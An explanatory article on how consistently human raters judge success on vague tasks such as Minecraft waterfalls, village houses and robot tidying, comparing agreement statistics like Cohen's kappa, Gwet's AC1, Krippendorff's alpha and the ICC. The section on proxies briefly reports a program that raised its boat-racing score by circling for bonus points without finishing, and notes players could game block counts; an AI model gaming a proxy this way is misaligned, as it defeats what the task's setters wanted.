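# How consistently people judge success on vague everyday tasks

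## What are raters asked to decide when a task is vague?

A task is vague when its wording leaves unclear whether some possible results count as success. "Make the garden look nice" is vague, whereas "Water the six tomato plants" is close to precise. Many of the things people ask of each other at home and at work are vague, and usually nobody measures how well they were done. When somebody wants to rank many attempts, award a prize or find out whether a robot is improving, and no instrument can measure the results, they usually ask people to judge them. A person who judges results in this way is a rater, and the quality they judge ("nice", in the garden example) is the criterion.

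Raters differ from one another, and the same rater may answer differently a week later. Anyone who relies on their answers therefore needs to know how much they agree and what agreement would prove.

### Three tasks and their wording

Research on game-playing programs and household robots provides good examples because researchers in these fields have to write down and publish their tasks. Two of the tasks below come from BASALT, a competition that began in 2021 for programs that play Minecraft, a video game in which players walk through a landscape of blocks that they can dig up and place. People then watched videos of the programs' attempts.

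*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the instructions from the 2022 competition. In the waterfall task, the player starts in the mountains with a water bucket and a few tools, and has five minutes to build a "beautiful waterfall" and then move to a good spot to "take a scenic picture" of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the view on the screen when the player ends the game serves as the picture.

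In the house task, the player has twelve minutes and a stock of building materials. The player is told to build a new house "in the style of the village", in an "appropriate location", without harming the village, and then to turn slowly so that a viewer can see the walls and roof. The organisers clarified that the house should be somewhere appropriate, such as beside the village path, and that harm includes taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. The house need not copy its neighbours exactly, and the organisers were more interested in slight deviations that kept the style.

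Even this explanation leaves gaps, and its wording varied between sources. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021), the original proposal, ruled out damage to the village "in any way". The short description on AIcrowd's *BuildVillageHouse* page uses "harming", while the documentation from MineRL, the project that supplies the game software, uses "damaging". The 2022 clarifications allow the player to reshape the ground to make room for the house, but a rater who had only the 2021 wording could reasonably count a flattened hillside as damage.

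The household task is tidying a living room. In *TidyBot*, a study of a robot that picks things up and puts them away, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) describe tidying as moving every object on the floor to its "proper place". They add that the proper place is highly personal, since one person keeps shirts in a drawer, another on a shelf, and a third on hangers in a closet. In *Housekeep*, a simulated version of the same chore, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) point out that specifying the task fully would be tedious, because somebody would have to write a rule for where every object may and may not go.

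Each task mixes parts that anyone could check with parts that call for judgement.

| Task | What a quick check could settle | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Waterfall | Did the player place water so that it falls? Was that waterfall in view at the end? | Is the waterfall beautiful? Is the view scenic? |
| Village house | Did the player attack a villager or break an existing house? Did the tour show every wall? | Does the house suit the style? Is the location appropriate? |
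| Living room | Is anything still on the floor? | Is each thing in its proper place? Is the room tidy enough? |

The rating forms for the 2022 competition roughly follow this division. They appear in *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), the collection of data from that competition. Raters watched two videos side by side and first answered "direct questions" about each player, such as whether the player had created a waterfall or harmed the village. They then compared the players on questions such as which one chose the better location, took the better "picture", or built the house that better matched the "style" of the village. Finally, they decided which player was better overall, with a draw allowed, and had to justify their answer in writing.

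The division between the two columns is less clear than the table suggests. "Did the player harm the village?" is a direct question on the form, but raters must still decide whether the flattened hillside counts as harm. Whether a player has built a house may also be a matter of degree if the result is two walls and half a roof. The organisers evidently thought so, since they asked which structure seemed most like a house. The division is still useful. One program in the 2022 competition made waterfalls at close to the human rate but chose poor locations and took poor pictures, and a checklist with only the direct questions would not have shown that.

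### Where the wording runs out

Philosophers and linguists have long studied vague words, and their distinctions fit these tasks well. Égré's encyclopedia article *Vagueness* (2026) describes several ways a word can lack a definite meaning, three of which matter here.

**No sharp boundary.** A living room with one sock on the floor is probably tidy, and a room with forty things on the floor is not. No particular object makes the difference. Égré models words of this sort with an open threshold: "tall" means taller than some height *t*, and *t* is uncertain. The same can be done for "tidy". Suppose that each rater passes a room if the number of stray objects is below a personal limit, and that these limits follow a bell curve with an average of five and a standard deviation of two. (The numbers are invented.) The share of raters who pass a room with *x* stray objects is then

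P(pass) = 1 − Φ((*x* − 5) / 2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, that is, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. About 98% of raters pass a room with one stray object, 50% pass a room with five, and 2% pass a room with nine.

If a share *p* of all raters would pass the room, two raters drawn at random give the same verdict with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is about 96% for the room with one stray object and 50% for the room with five, even though the raters and their standards are the same. So agreement on "tidy" depends heavily on how many of the rooms are borderline, and a study that uses only spotless and wrecked rooms will find excellent agreement. The mathematician Émile Borel, whom Égré cites, thought in 1907 that whether some grains form a "heap" was a question "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer".

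The house should suit the village, stand in a good place and do no harm, but the instructions to raters don't specify how much each quality should count. Imagine two houses scored out of ten for style, location and absence of harm. House A is handsome, but the player tore up a farm to build it, so it gets 9, 8 and 3. House B is plain and harmless and gets 5, 6 and 10. With equal weights, B wins by 21 to 20. If style counts double, A wins by 29 to 26. Two raters could therefore give identical answers to all the specific questions on the form, which the instructions describe as a help in deciding, and still disagree about which player was better overall, without either of them having overlooked anything.

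People may set different thresholds and consider different qualities relevant, and Égré counts much of the resulting disagreement as permissible. Who counts as "old" depends partly on whether a 16-year-old or a 50-year-old is answering. Whether the living room is tidy also depends on whose standard applies, and roboticists have dealt with this in quite different ways.

Before the robot starts tidying, Wu and colleagues ask the user for a handful of examples of where things go (yellow shirts in the drawer, dark purple shirts in the closet), which a language model turns into general rules. In their test set of 96 written scenarios, the score is the share of objects placed in the receptacle that the given preferences require. The system reached 91.2% on objects that were not among the examples. This figure is clear, but it measures whether objects are where a particular person wants them rather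 than whether the room is tidy.

Kant and colleagues collected ten opinions on each pairing of an object with a type of room, and they count an object as correctly placed if more than half of the people marked that spot as correct. If six out of ten people would accept medicine in a kitchen cabinet, the cabinet counts as correct even in the homes of the other four. *Autonomous Planning Based on Spatial Concepts to Tidy Up Home Environments* (2020) takes a more cautious approach, in which the robot should ask the user whenever an object has no definite place.

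Asking the speaker what they meant may not always help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Charles Sanders Peirce's 1902 definition, under which a statement is vague if it is uncertain whether the speaker would have regarded some possible situations as allowed or excluded. The uncertainty must come from the speaker's own unsettled habits of language, not from the listener's ignorance. Someone who says "build it in the style of the village" may never have considered a house with the right walls and a flat roof, and may have no answer ready. Some philosophers disagree and hold that every vague word has an exact boundary that nobody knows. Égré calls this view controversial and prefers to combine uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about the facts. When two raters disagree about a borderline room, one of them has made a mistake if an exact boundary exists, but perhaps neither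 has if it doesn't.

### Agreement and correctness

Inter-rater reliability is how much different raters agree about the same results, such as whether two people who watch the same pair of waterfall videos prefer the same one. Intra-rater reliability is how consistently one rater repeats a judgement later, such as when seeing the same village house again after a month. Vague words make both harder to achieve. Égré cites a 1978 experiment in which people disagreed with each other about whether an elevator is a vehicle and were also inconsistent in their own answers.

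Validity is whether raters are judging the right thing, which neither kind of reliability measures. For example, raters asked to judge how scenic a view is might instead judge the height of the waterfall. Raters should ultimately judge intended success, which means doing what the person who set the task wanted. For the village house, this is a building that fits in with its neighbours and was built without harming them. A proxy is a visible or countable feature that usually goes with intended success but can occur without it. A clear floor, for example, is a proxy for a tidy room.

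Proxies are often useful for judging success on a vague task. In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues use the number of right mouse clicks to estimate how many blocks a player has placed, since a player who places no blocks has presumably not built a house. They also warn against making such counts a target, because a player could easily exploit them by placing two hundred blocks in a heap. In *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe a program that learned to raise its score in a boat-racing game by circling forever to collect bonus points, without ever finishing the race.

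Raters can also mistake a proxy for success, and they can do so unanimously. Suppose three raters look at photographs of ten living rooms, each with a sofa bed, taken from the door. Six rooms have a clear floor, but in two of those, somebody has pushed all the toys and clothes under the bed. Each rater passes the six rooms with a clear floor, fails the other four, and does the same a week later. Inter-rater and intra-rater reliability are both perfect. Yet two of the six passes are wrong if the owner wanted things put away, and Wu and colleagues would count an object under the bed as in the wrong place. Adding similar raters who look at the same photographs would only make the mistake look better established.

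Shah and colleagues, who organised BASALT, anticipated both problems in their 2021 proposal. They concede that they cannot ensure that different people will give exactly the same judgements, though they expect a repeat of the evaluation to produce similar results. They also write that raters may miss factors the organisers care about or give too much weight to unimportant ones. They do not regard this as a major problem for the competition, since the participants' job was to satisfy the raters. That seems fair for a contest with published rules. They accept that it would be a problem in real applications, where the raters' judgements would have to correspond to real value.

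They still used human raters because they saw no alternative. They argue that any other measure would probably need a formal specification of the task, and they had chosen these tasks because such specifications are hard to write. There is no answer key for checking the raters' judgments of "scenic", so their consistency matters a great deal.

If every picture has one right verdict, disagreement between two raters sets a minimum on the number of mistakes they made. Suppose they each pass or fail the same 100 waterfall pictures and differ on 30. Exactly one rater is wrong about each of those 30, so together they have made at least 30 mistakes, an average of at least 15 each. Agreement doesn't set a maximum, because two raters who never differ may both be wrong about any number of pictures.

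If "scenic" has no single right verdict, counting mistakes makes little sense, but disagreement between raters still makes the score unreliable. If two raters disagree on 30 pictures, the numbers they pass can differ by as much as 30. A program that rises from 50 passes to 60 may have improved, or a more lenient rater may have judged the second batch.

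## Which statistic measures agreement, and what does its number mean?

If two raters give the same judgment on 70 of 100 waterfall pictures, their raw agreement is 0.70. With more than two raters, researchers usually average this share over every pair. Raw agreement is easy to understand, but some of it would occur even if nobody looked at the pictures. Two people who judged by tossing coins would agree on about 50 of the 100. If the form had five levels instead of two, random picks would match on about 20.

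Most other statistics are designed to remove this luck. They differ mainly in how they estimate it, how many raters they allow, and whether they give partial credit for near misses. None of them can correct for badly collected ratings. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, ask for raters who work independently from common instructions, and for items that are roughly a random sample of the material. If two raters discuss each room before writing anything down, even perfect agreement is little evidence that they would have reached the same judgments separately.

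### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 for two raters who sort the same items into categories. The formula is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is raw agreement and *p*ₑ is chance agreement. To find *p*ₑ, imagine that each rater keeps his or her own proportion of "yes" answers but hands them out without looking at the items. If the raters say yes to shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the items, they will then coincide on

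*p*ₑ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two raters label 100 rooms as tidy or not tidy on each of two streets. Half the rooms are tidy on the first street (case A), and most are tidy on the second (case B).

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
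| Both say tidy | 40 | 75 |
| Both say not tidy | 40 | 5 |
| Only the first rater says tidy | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second rater says tidy | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.745 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

In case A, each rater calls 50 rooms tidy. Chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. In case B, each rater calls 85 rooms tidy. Chance agreement is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22.

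The raters disagree about 20 rooms in each case, but they agree less often in case B about which rooms are untidy. In case A, when one rater calls a room untidy, the other agrees 40 times out of 50. In case B, the other agrees only 5 times out of 15, so a second rater would reject two thirds of the first rater's list of untidy rooms.

### When most rooms are tidy

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to tables like case B, where raw agreement is high but kappa is low. Statisticians still argue about these tables, and *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* is one of many later articles about them.

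Kappa can fall as the mix of tidy and untidy rooms changes, even if the raters stay equally accurate. Suppose every room has a right answer and each rater finds it 90% of the time, independently of the other. They will agree on 82% of the rooms whatever the mix, but kappa will be 0.64 if half of the rooms are tidy, 0.39 if 90% are, and 0.25 if 95% are. So when people track a robot over several years, kappa will tend to fall as the robot gets better at tidying, even if the raters are as careful as before.

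The statistician Kilem Gwet regards this as a defect. In *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), he proposed a coefficient called AC1. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

*p*ₑ = [1 / (*K* − 1)] × Σ π*ₖ*(1 − π*ₖ*),

where *K* is the number of categories and π*ₖ* is the average share of ratings that fall in category *k*. With two categories this is simply 2π(1 − π), which never exceeds 0.5. Gwet's reasoning is that raters guess only on the items they find hard, and that a guess between two labels will match about half the time. He objects that kappa's chance term can take any value from 0 to 1, depending on how common each label is.

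In case A, AC1 is 0.60, the same as kappa. In case B, AC1's chance term is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, so AC1 is (0.80 − 0.255) / (1 − 0.255), or about 0.73.

Such differences also occur in real data. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* applied both coefficients to clinicians' diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. Four pairs of raters had raw agreement between 88% and 100%. Their kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1.000, and their AC1 values were 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1.000.

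AC1 can be high even when raters answer at random. If two raters never look at the rooms and each say "tidy" at random 85% of the time, they will agree on about 74.5% of the rooms. AC1 will be about 0.66, while kappa will be about 0. Hayes and Krippendorff think a coefficient should be zero when the ratings have no statistical connection with the items, and AC1 doesn't meet this condition when one label dominates.

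AC1 also depends on how many options the form offers. If the form in case A had a third option, "unsure", that nobody ticked, *K* would be 3, the chance term would fall from 0.50 to 0.25, and AC1 would rise from 0.60 to 0.73. Hayes and Krippendorff object to an older coefficient, Bennett's *S*, for the same reason. They want the chance term to be based on the categories that raters actually used.

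Whether kappa's fall in case B is a flaw depends on the question. Raw agreement measures how often a second rater would confirm the first, and 0.80 is correct for that purpose. But if the question is whether the ratings distinguish tidy rooms from untidy ones, the low kappa is a fair warning, because the raters agreed on only five untidy rooms. Kappas are hard to compare between collections with very different pass rates, and a reader who has only the coefficient can't tell which case it came from. Printing the four counts solves most of this problem.

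A less well-known weakness of kappa is that it can rise when raters differ on how common each category is. Suppose one rater in case A is more lenient and calls all 20 disputed rooms tidy, so that this rater calls 60 rooms tidy and the other calls 40 tidy. Raw agreement is still 0.80, but chance agreement drops to 0.48 and kappa rises slightly, to about 0.62. Hayes and Krippendorff complain that kappa in effect penalises raters for agreeing on how common each category is. An earlier coefficient, William Scott's pi (1955), avoids this by using the raters' average proportions to calculate chance agreement, and stays at 0.60.

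### Near misses, more raters and missing ratings

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike. If the form has four levels from "spotless" to "wrecked", a rater who says "spotless" when the other says "fairly tidy" loses as much as one who says "wrecked". Cohen added a weighted version for ordered categories in 1968, as the review *Beyond kappa* (1999) recounts. It can be written as

κ*w* = 1 − (Σ *w* × observed share) / (Σ *w* × share expected by chance),

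where the sums run over all pairs of categories and the weight *w* is zero for a match and grows with the distance between the two categories.

The choice of weights can change kappa a great deal. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed how two neurologists classed 149 patients in Winnipeg as certain, probable, possible or doubtful cases of multiple sclerosis, with "doubtful" also covering patients who definitely did not have it. The neurologists chose the same class for 64 patients, or 43%, and neighbouring classes for another 64. Calculated from these classifications, unweighted kappa is about 0.21. It is 0.38 if disagreements are weighted by how many classes apart they are, and 0.52 if they are weighted by the square of that distance. If neighbouring classes count as full agreement, as in one scheme Landis and Koch consider, it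 is about 0.60. Readers therefore need to know the weights to interpret a weighted kappa.

For more than two raters and unordered categories, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which Joseph Fleiss published in 1971. It is based on the share of rater pairs who agree on each item. If four out of five raters call a room tidy, six of the ten possible pairs agree, so the room scores 0.6. The average over all rooms replaces *p*ₒ in the kappa formula, and chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all ratings. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, as Hayes and Krippendorff point out. The raters may change from room to room, but in the original version every room needs the same number of ratings.

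Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the collection, whichever items they belong to. The user chooses how to measure disagreement. For unordered categories it is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. For scores it is the squared difference, and for ranks it depends on how many of the ratings lie between the two ranks. In the two-table example alpha is 0.60 for case A and 0.22 for case B, so anyone who objects to kappa's behaviour there will have the same objection to alpha.

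*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example with four raters, 12 items and values from 1 to 5. Seven of the 48 possible ratings are missing. One item has only one rating, which can't be compared with another, so the calculation drops it and uses the other 40. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as category names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as scores. The last two are higher because they give less weight to disagreements between neighbouring values, and most of the disagreements in the example are of that kind.

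### A strict rater and a lenient rater

When raters give numerical scores, researchers often report an intraclass correlation, or ICC. The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. Different versions of the ICC can give very different values for the same scores.

Suppose a lenient rater gives four rooms 9, 7, 5 and 3 out of ten, and a strict rater gives the same rooms 6, 4, 2 and 0. They put the rooms in the same order with the same gaps, but the strict rater is always three points lower. An analysis of variance, which splits the variation in scores into parts, estimates a variance of 6.67 between the rooms, 4.5 between the raters and zero for everything else. (How to split disagreement more finely is a matter for a later section.)

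The consistency ICC ignores the steady gap between the raters:

6.67 / (6.67 + 0) = 1.00.

The absolute-agreement ICC includes it:

6.67 / (6.67 + 4.5 + 0) ≈ 0.60.

If one person scores every room and the best room wins a prize, the consistency ICC is probably the right one, since both raters would choose the same winner. If five points is a pass, the absolute-agreement ICC is the safer choice, because the lenient rater passes three rooms and the strict rater passes one. It is also safer when different people score different rooms, because a room's score then depends partly on who scored it.

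Some familiar statistics don't reflect the gap. The ordinary correlation between these two raters is 1.00, and so is Cronbach's alpha, which is common in survey research and unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha. Hayes and Krippendorff reject Cronbach's alpha as a measure of agreement for this reason, though they accept it as a measure of how reliable an average score is. Krippendorff's alpha for scores does reflect the gap and is 0.46 here. *krippendorffsalpha*, a guide to a software package, connects this version with a simpler analysis of variance that doesn't separate differences between raters from other noise. That is why this alpha is lower than the absolute-agreement ICC.

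An ICC may also describe either a single rater's scores or the average of several raters' scores. For the four rooms, the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.60 for one rater's score and 0.75 for the average of both. "ICC = 0.75" could therefore mean that individual raters agree fairly well, or that they agree less well and the figure describes their average score.

| Statistic | Raters | Type of judgement | Missing ratings |
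|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two, or more if averaged over pairs | Mostly categories | Can use any item with two ratings |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two throughout | Categories | Leaves out items that one rater skipped |
| Weighted kappa | The same two throughout | Ranks, or scores on a short scale | Leaves out items that one rater skipped |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more, who may change between items | Categories | Original version needs equal numbers of ratings |
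| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more, who may change between items | Categories, ranks or scores | Can use any item with two ratings |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Categories (a version called AC2 covers ranks and scores) | Extended versions allow gaps |
| ICC | Two or more | Scores | Usual formulas need a complete table |

When two people judge whether rooms pass or fail as tidy, Cohen's kappa and the raw counts are usually enough. If a dozen volunteers each rate whichever rooms they have time for, Krippendorff's alpha is the obvious choice. Choices between two videos, as in the Minecraft competition, are also categories ("left", "right" or "draw"), but the reliability of a ranking built from them is a separate problem.

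### Two studies from 2026

PlaySuite is a collection of more than 5,000 small video games for testing whether AI programs can play unfamiliar games. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence*, Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026) had six people rate 60 gameplay videos to check an automatic judge of the programs' progress. The raters worked independently, without knowing which program was playing, and used five levels, from no progress to a completed game. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated using squared differences between levels, was 0.624, but two people's ratings were within one level of each other in 93.0% of comparisons.

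These figures are compatible because "within one level" counts ratings of 1 and 2 as agreement, which is not a demanding test on a five-level scale. Two raters who chose levels at random without watching the videos would agree by this measure 52% of the time if they used all five levels equally. They would agree 84% of the time if they used only the bottom three levels, with shares of 40%, 40% and 20%. The programs in PlaySuite made little progress overall, and their average scores for most types of game were below 1. If the 60 videos were similar, much of the 93.0% agreement may have been due to chance.

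Alpha allows for this, and it penalises a gap of two levels four times as heavily as a gap of one. The value of 0.624 is perhaps a little disappointing for a criterion this concrete. The levels depend on visible events, such as entering a new area or increasing the score for "partial" progress, which should leave less room for taste than "scenic" does. When Varghese and colleagues added the automatic judge as a seventh rater, alpha fell slightly, to 0.605.

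Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026), in *iOSWorld*, studied programs that carry out tasks on a simulated iPhone, such as booking a restaurant table and posting the details to a group chat. They too used an automatic judge, and compared its verdicts with human ratings of 128 attempts. The judge and the human raters agreed 89% of the time on whether the whole task had succeeded (kappa = 0.77), and 86% of the time on 1,094 smaller criteria, such as whether the program had opened the right app (kappa = 0.69).

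The kappas here measure each person's agreement with the judge, not agreement between people. Four people graded 47, 28, 27 and 26 attempts, which add up to 128, so it seems that no two of them graded the same attempt. Their individual kappas ranged from 0.64 to 0.92 on whole tasks. The person with 0.64 may have had unusual standards or a more difficult set of attempts, and we can't tell which unless someone else grades the same attempts.

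Jang and colleagues attribute the lower kappa on the smaller criteria to their 67% pass rate, which raised chance agreement and made kappa "mechanically lower". This is the same mechanism as in case B, but it explains only a small part of the drop from 0.77 to 0.69. A 67% pass rate gives chance agreement of about 0.56, compared with about 0.53 on whole tasks, where people passed 35% and the judge passed 39%. If chance agreement on the criteria had also been 0.53, kappa would have been about 0.71. Most of the drop occurred because the judge and the people disagreed more often on the criteria.

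The disagreements were also unevenly spread. There were none on the 27 criteria about whether the program had tapped or selected something, while the disagreement rate was 15.6% on 289 criteria that Jang and colleagues class as semantic. They note that these criteria also leave people the most room for interpretation.

### Where the verbal labels come from

Many papers translate their coefficient into words, usually with a table from Landis and Koch's article. Landis and Koch label a kappa below zero "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Jang and colleagues, for example, describe their 0.77 as substantial.

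Landis and Koch offered these labels to keep their wording consistent while they discussed the two neurologists. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and gave no evidence that a kappa of 0.61 was good enough for any particular purpose. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* favors a later version by the statistician Douglas Altman, in which "substantial" becomes "good" and "almost perfect" becomes "very good", partly because "almost perfect" seems too good to be true. Altman's version also calls a kappa of 0.15 "poor", where Landis and Koch called it "slight".

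Krippendorff sets stricter thresholds in his textbook on content analysis. He calls for an alpha of at least 0.800 and allows only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.800. The rule began as the working policy of a 1960s study of violence on television, so it also reflects what one group of researchers was willing to accept. The PlaySuite raters' 0.624 is "substantial" in Landis and Koch's table but too low even for tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule.

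It's also risky to apply one coefficient's labels to another. In case B, the same ratings give a kappa of 0.22, which would be "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale, and an AC1 of 0.73, which would be "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using these labels for AC1.

A sensible threshold depends on how the ratings will be used. Suppose the same two raters, each right 90% of the time, judge two cleaning robots, one that leaves 70% of rooms tidy and one that leaves 60%. Their kappa will be about 0.62. If each robot cleans 500 rooms and one rater judges each room, the expected pass rates are 66% and 58%. The raters' mistakes narrow the gap from ten points to eight, but with so many rooms it will usually still be clear which robot is better. Their ratings would be a poor basis for deciding whether to pay a cleaner for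 a particular room, because one verdict in ten would be wrong.

This works only if the mistakes are unrelated to which robot is being judged. The neurologists show how that can fail. The original investigators wanted to compare patients in Winnipeg with patients in New Orleans. From the same Winnipeg records, the Winnipeg neurologist diagnosed certain multiple sclerosis in 56% of patients, and the New Orleans neurologist in 30%. If each had seen only patients from his own city, the disease might have appeared far more common in Winnipeg even if the patients had been alike. Including more patients would have made this false difference look more certain. For that comparison, the gap between the neurologists matters more than any label for their kappa.

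### Why 30 rooms are not enough

A coefficient from a sample of rooms is an estimate of what the raters would achieve on all the rooms of that kind. Suppose that the raters in case A had seen only 30 rooms and had agreed in the same proportions, with 12 tidy, 12 untidy and 6 disputed. Kappa would again be 0.60. Its standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary between samples, is

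SE = √[*p*ₒ(1 − *p*ₒ) / *n*] / (1 − *p*ₑ) = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 30) / 0.50 ≈ 0.15.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 0.31 to 0.89. In Landis and Koch's table, that ranges from "fair" to "almost perfect" agreement. With 100 rooms, the interval is 0.44 to 0.76. Roughly 250 rooms would be needed to narrow it to 0.1 on either side of the estimate.

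The estimate is less precise in Case B because it depends mostly on a few untidy rooms. With 100 rooms, a fuller version of the formula gives an interval from about −0.03 to 0.46, so the raters might agree no more than they would by chance.

There is no simple formula for the uncertainty in alpha, so Hayes and Krippendorff recommend a bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples from the existing ratings and recalculates the coefficient each time. In their example, five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate, from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Not everyone rated every article, so there were 159 ratings instead of 200. Alpha for ranks was 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They estimate a 95% probability that the true value was below 0.80, a common threshold, and about a 1% probability that it was below 0.70, another common threshold. The true uncertainty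 may be somewhat greater, because their method draws pairs of ratings instead of whole articles, and pairs from the same article are not independent.

Varghese and colleagues report an alpha of 0.624 without an interval. An interval as wide as the one for the newspaper articles would run from about 0.57 to 0.67, leaving it uncertain whether the raters' agreement fell below Krippendorff's lower threshold.

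Gwet would account for this uncertainty when assigning labels. In his handbook chapter *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, he notes that a coefficient of 0.50 from ten items, two raters and two categories is not statistically distinguishable from zero, though it is "moderate" on every published scale he knows. He also simulated purely random ratings and found that the usual approach could label their agreement "excellent". He would instead give a coefficient the highest label that its true value reaches with more than 95% probability. Under this rule, a kappa of 0.60 is "moderate" if it comes from the 100 rooms in case A, but only "fair" if it comes from 30 rooms.

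Rating more rooms would narrow the intervals for case A, but those intervals only describe how much these two raters would agree on other rooms. They would be just as narrow if both raters happened to be unusually strict. Finding out whether a third person would agree with them requires ratings from a third person.

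## How did people judge waterfalls and village houses in Minecraft?

The BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 produced thousands of human judgements of waterfalls and village houses in Minecraft. Their other two tasks were to find a cave, and to build a pen next to a village house and get two animals of the same kind into it. The judgements are still direct evidence of how people apply criteria like "scenic" and "in the style of the village", although the programs that competed are out of date.

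In both years, raters compared pairs of videos that showed the same task from the same starting point. TrueSkill, a rating system for players of online games, turned their choices and draws into a score for each program, with a margin of uncertainty.

### Eight raters in 2021

In their proposal, Shah and colleagues planned to reduce variation between raters by showing them calibration examples first, then collecting enough comparisons for the remaining noise to average out. They budgeted about $100 per submission and allowed two weeks for the evaluation. It took thousands of comparisons and finished only about a week before the competition's December workshop. In their retrospective, they recommend allowing three months.

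They thank eight people for the comparisons that decided the winners. AIcrowd, the website that hosted the competition, had promised that the final raters would be paid contractors who were not competing.

The top three teams finished with average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and the fourth had 0.05. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that a second evaluation would have put the top three in a different order. Their figures support this. TrueSkill's margin of error (one standard deviation) for one program on one task was typically about 0.7. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, the margin is about 0.35 for a team's average and about 0.5 for the gap between two teams. The gap between first and third place was 0.12, so there was roughly a 40% chance that the third team was better than the first. There was also about a 16% chance that the fourth team was better than the third,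 although Shah and colleagues call the gap below the top three large.

The ratings separated the programs much more clearly on some tasks than on others. On the village house, the ten teams and the organisers' own sample program all scored within 0.30 of each other, less than half the margin of error for a single program, so their order means very little. On the waterfall, the winning team scored 2.81 and the next best 0.21. This lead won the team first prize, since its average on the other three tasks was slightly below zero.

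Even the margin of 0.7 may be too small, because it shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, while thousands of comparisons by eight people still reflect only those people's standards.

### Sixty-five raters in 2022

For the second competition, the organisers recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Candidates needed at least 10,000 accepted jobs and an acceptance rate of 99%. They also had to get 65% of the checkboxes right on a multiple-choice test about Minecraft, with questions such as what a bed is for, which creatures can hurt a player and which items a player can eat. The test could screen out people who had never played the game, but it did not cover scenery or building styles.

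Besides answering the direct questions and comparing location and style, raters judged which player seemed more human-like. For waterfalls, they also judged who moved more efficiently. For houses, they judged who was better at avoiding or clearing away stray blocks, who made better use of the types of block found in the village, and whose house looked better.

Raters had to write at least 100 characters to justify their overall choice. Milani and colleagues read these justifications and removed 417 answers (about 12%), mostly for problems such as duplicated or irrelevant text. This left 3,049 valid answers from 65 raters. They found the justifications very helpful for spotting careless work and recommend them for future competitions. However, the filter only checks whether a rater made an effort, so a thoughtful justification for choosing the uglier waterfall would have passed.

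The raters' justifications also give some idea of what they were judging. In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues print one justification for each task, chosen at random. The waterfall rater preferred a player who "didn't finish the tasks but at least they seemed to know how to navigate", because the other couldn't climb the mountain. That is a sensible way to choose between two failures, but it has nothing to do with beauty. The house rater preferred a player who had built a house, though with the wrong type of block. Two examples prove little, but when many programs fail at the basics, raters asked about a "scenic" waterfall may often be judging whether the player could climb.

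The whole exercise cost $14,849, or about $4.87 per valid answer. The organisers paid $3.75 for each answer, expecting it to take 15 minutes, but raters took about five on average. They spent about six and a quarter minutes per pair of houses. The human players who recorded demonstrations took about six and a half minutes to build a single house, and programs had up to twelve. The raters probably skipped much of the footage, unless many programs stopped early or the raters played the videos at higher speed. A rater who skips footage may see the finished house but miss the player breaking a villager's fence.

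### What a draw means

Raters called a draw in 37% of the valid answers, with large differences between tasks.

| Task | Valid answers | Draws | Draw rate | Answers that chose a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 722 | 201 | 27.8% | 521 |
| Waterfall | 682 | 210 | 30.8% | 472 |
| Animal pen | 914 | 404 | 44.2% | 510 |
| Village house | 731 | 320 | 43.8% | 411 |

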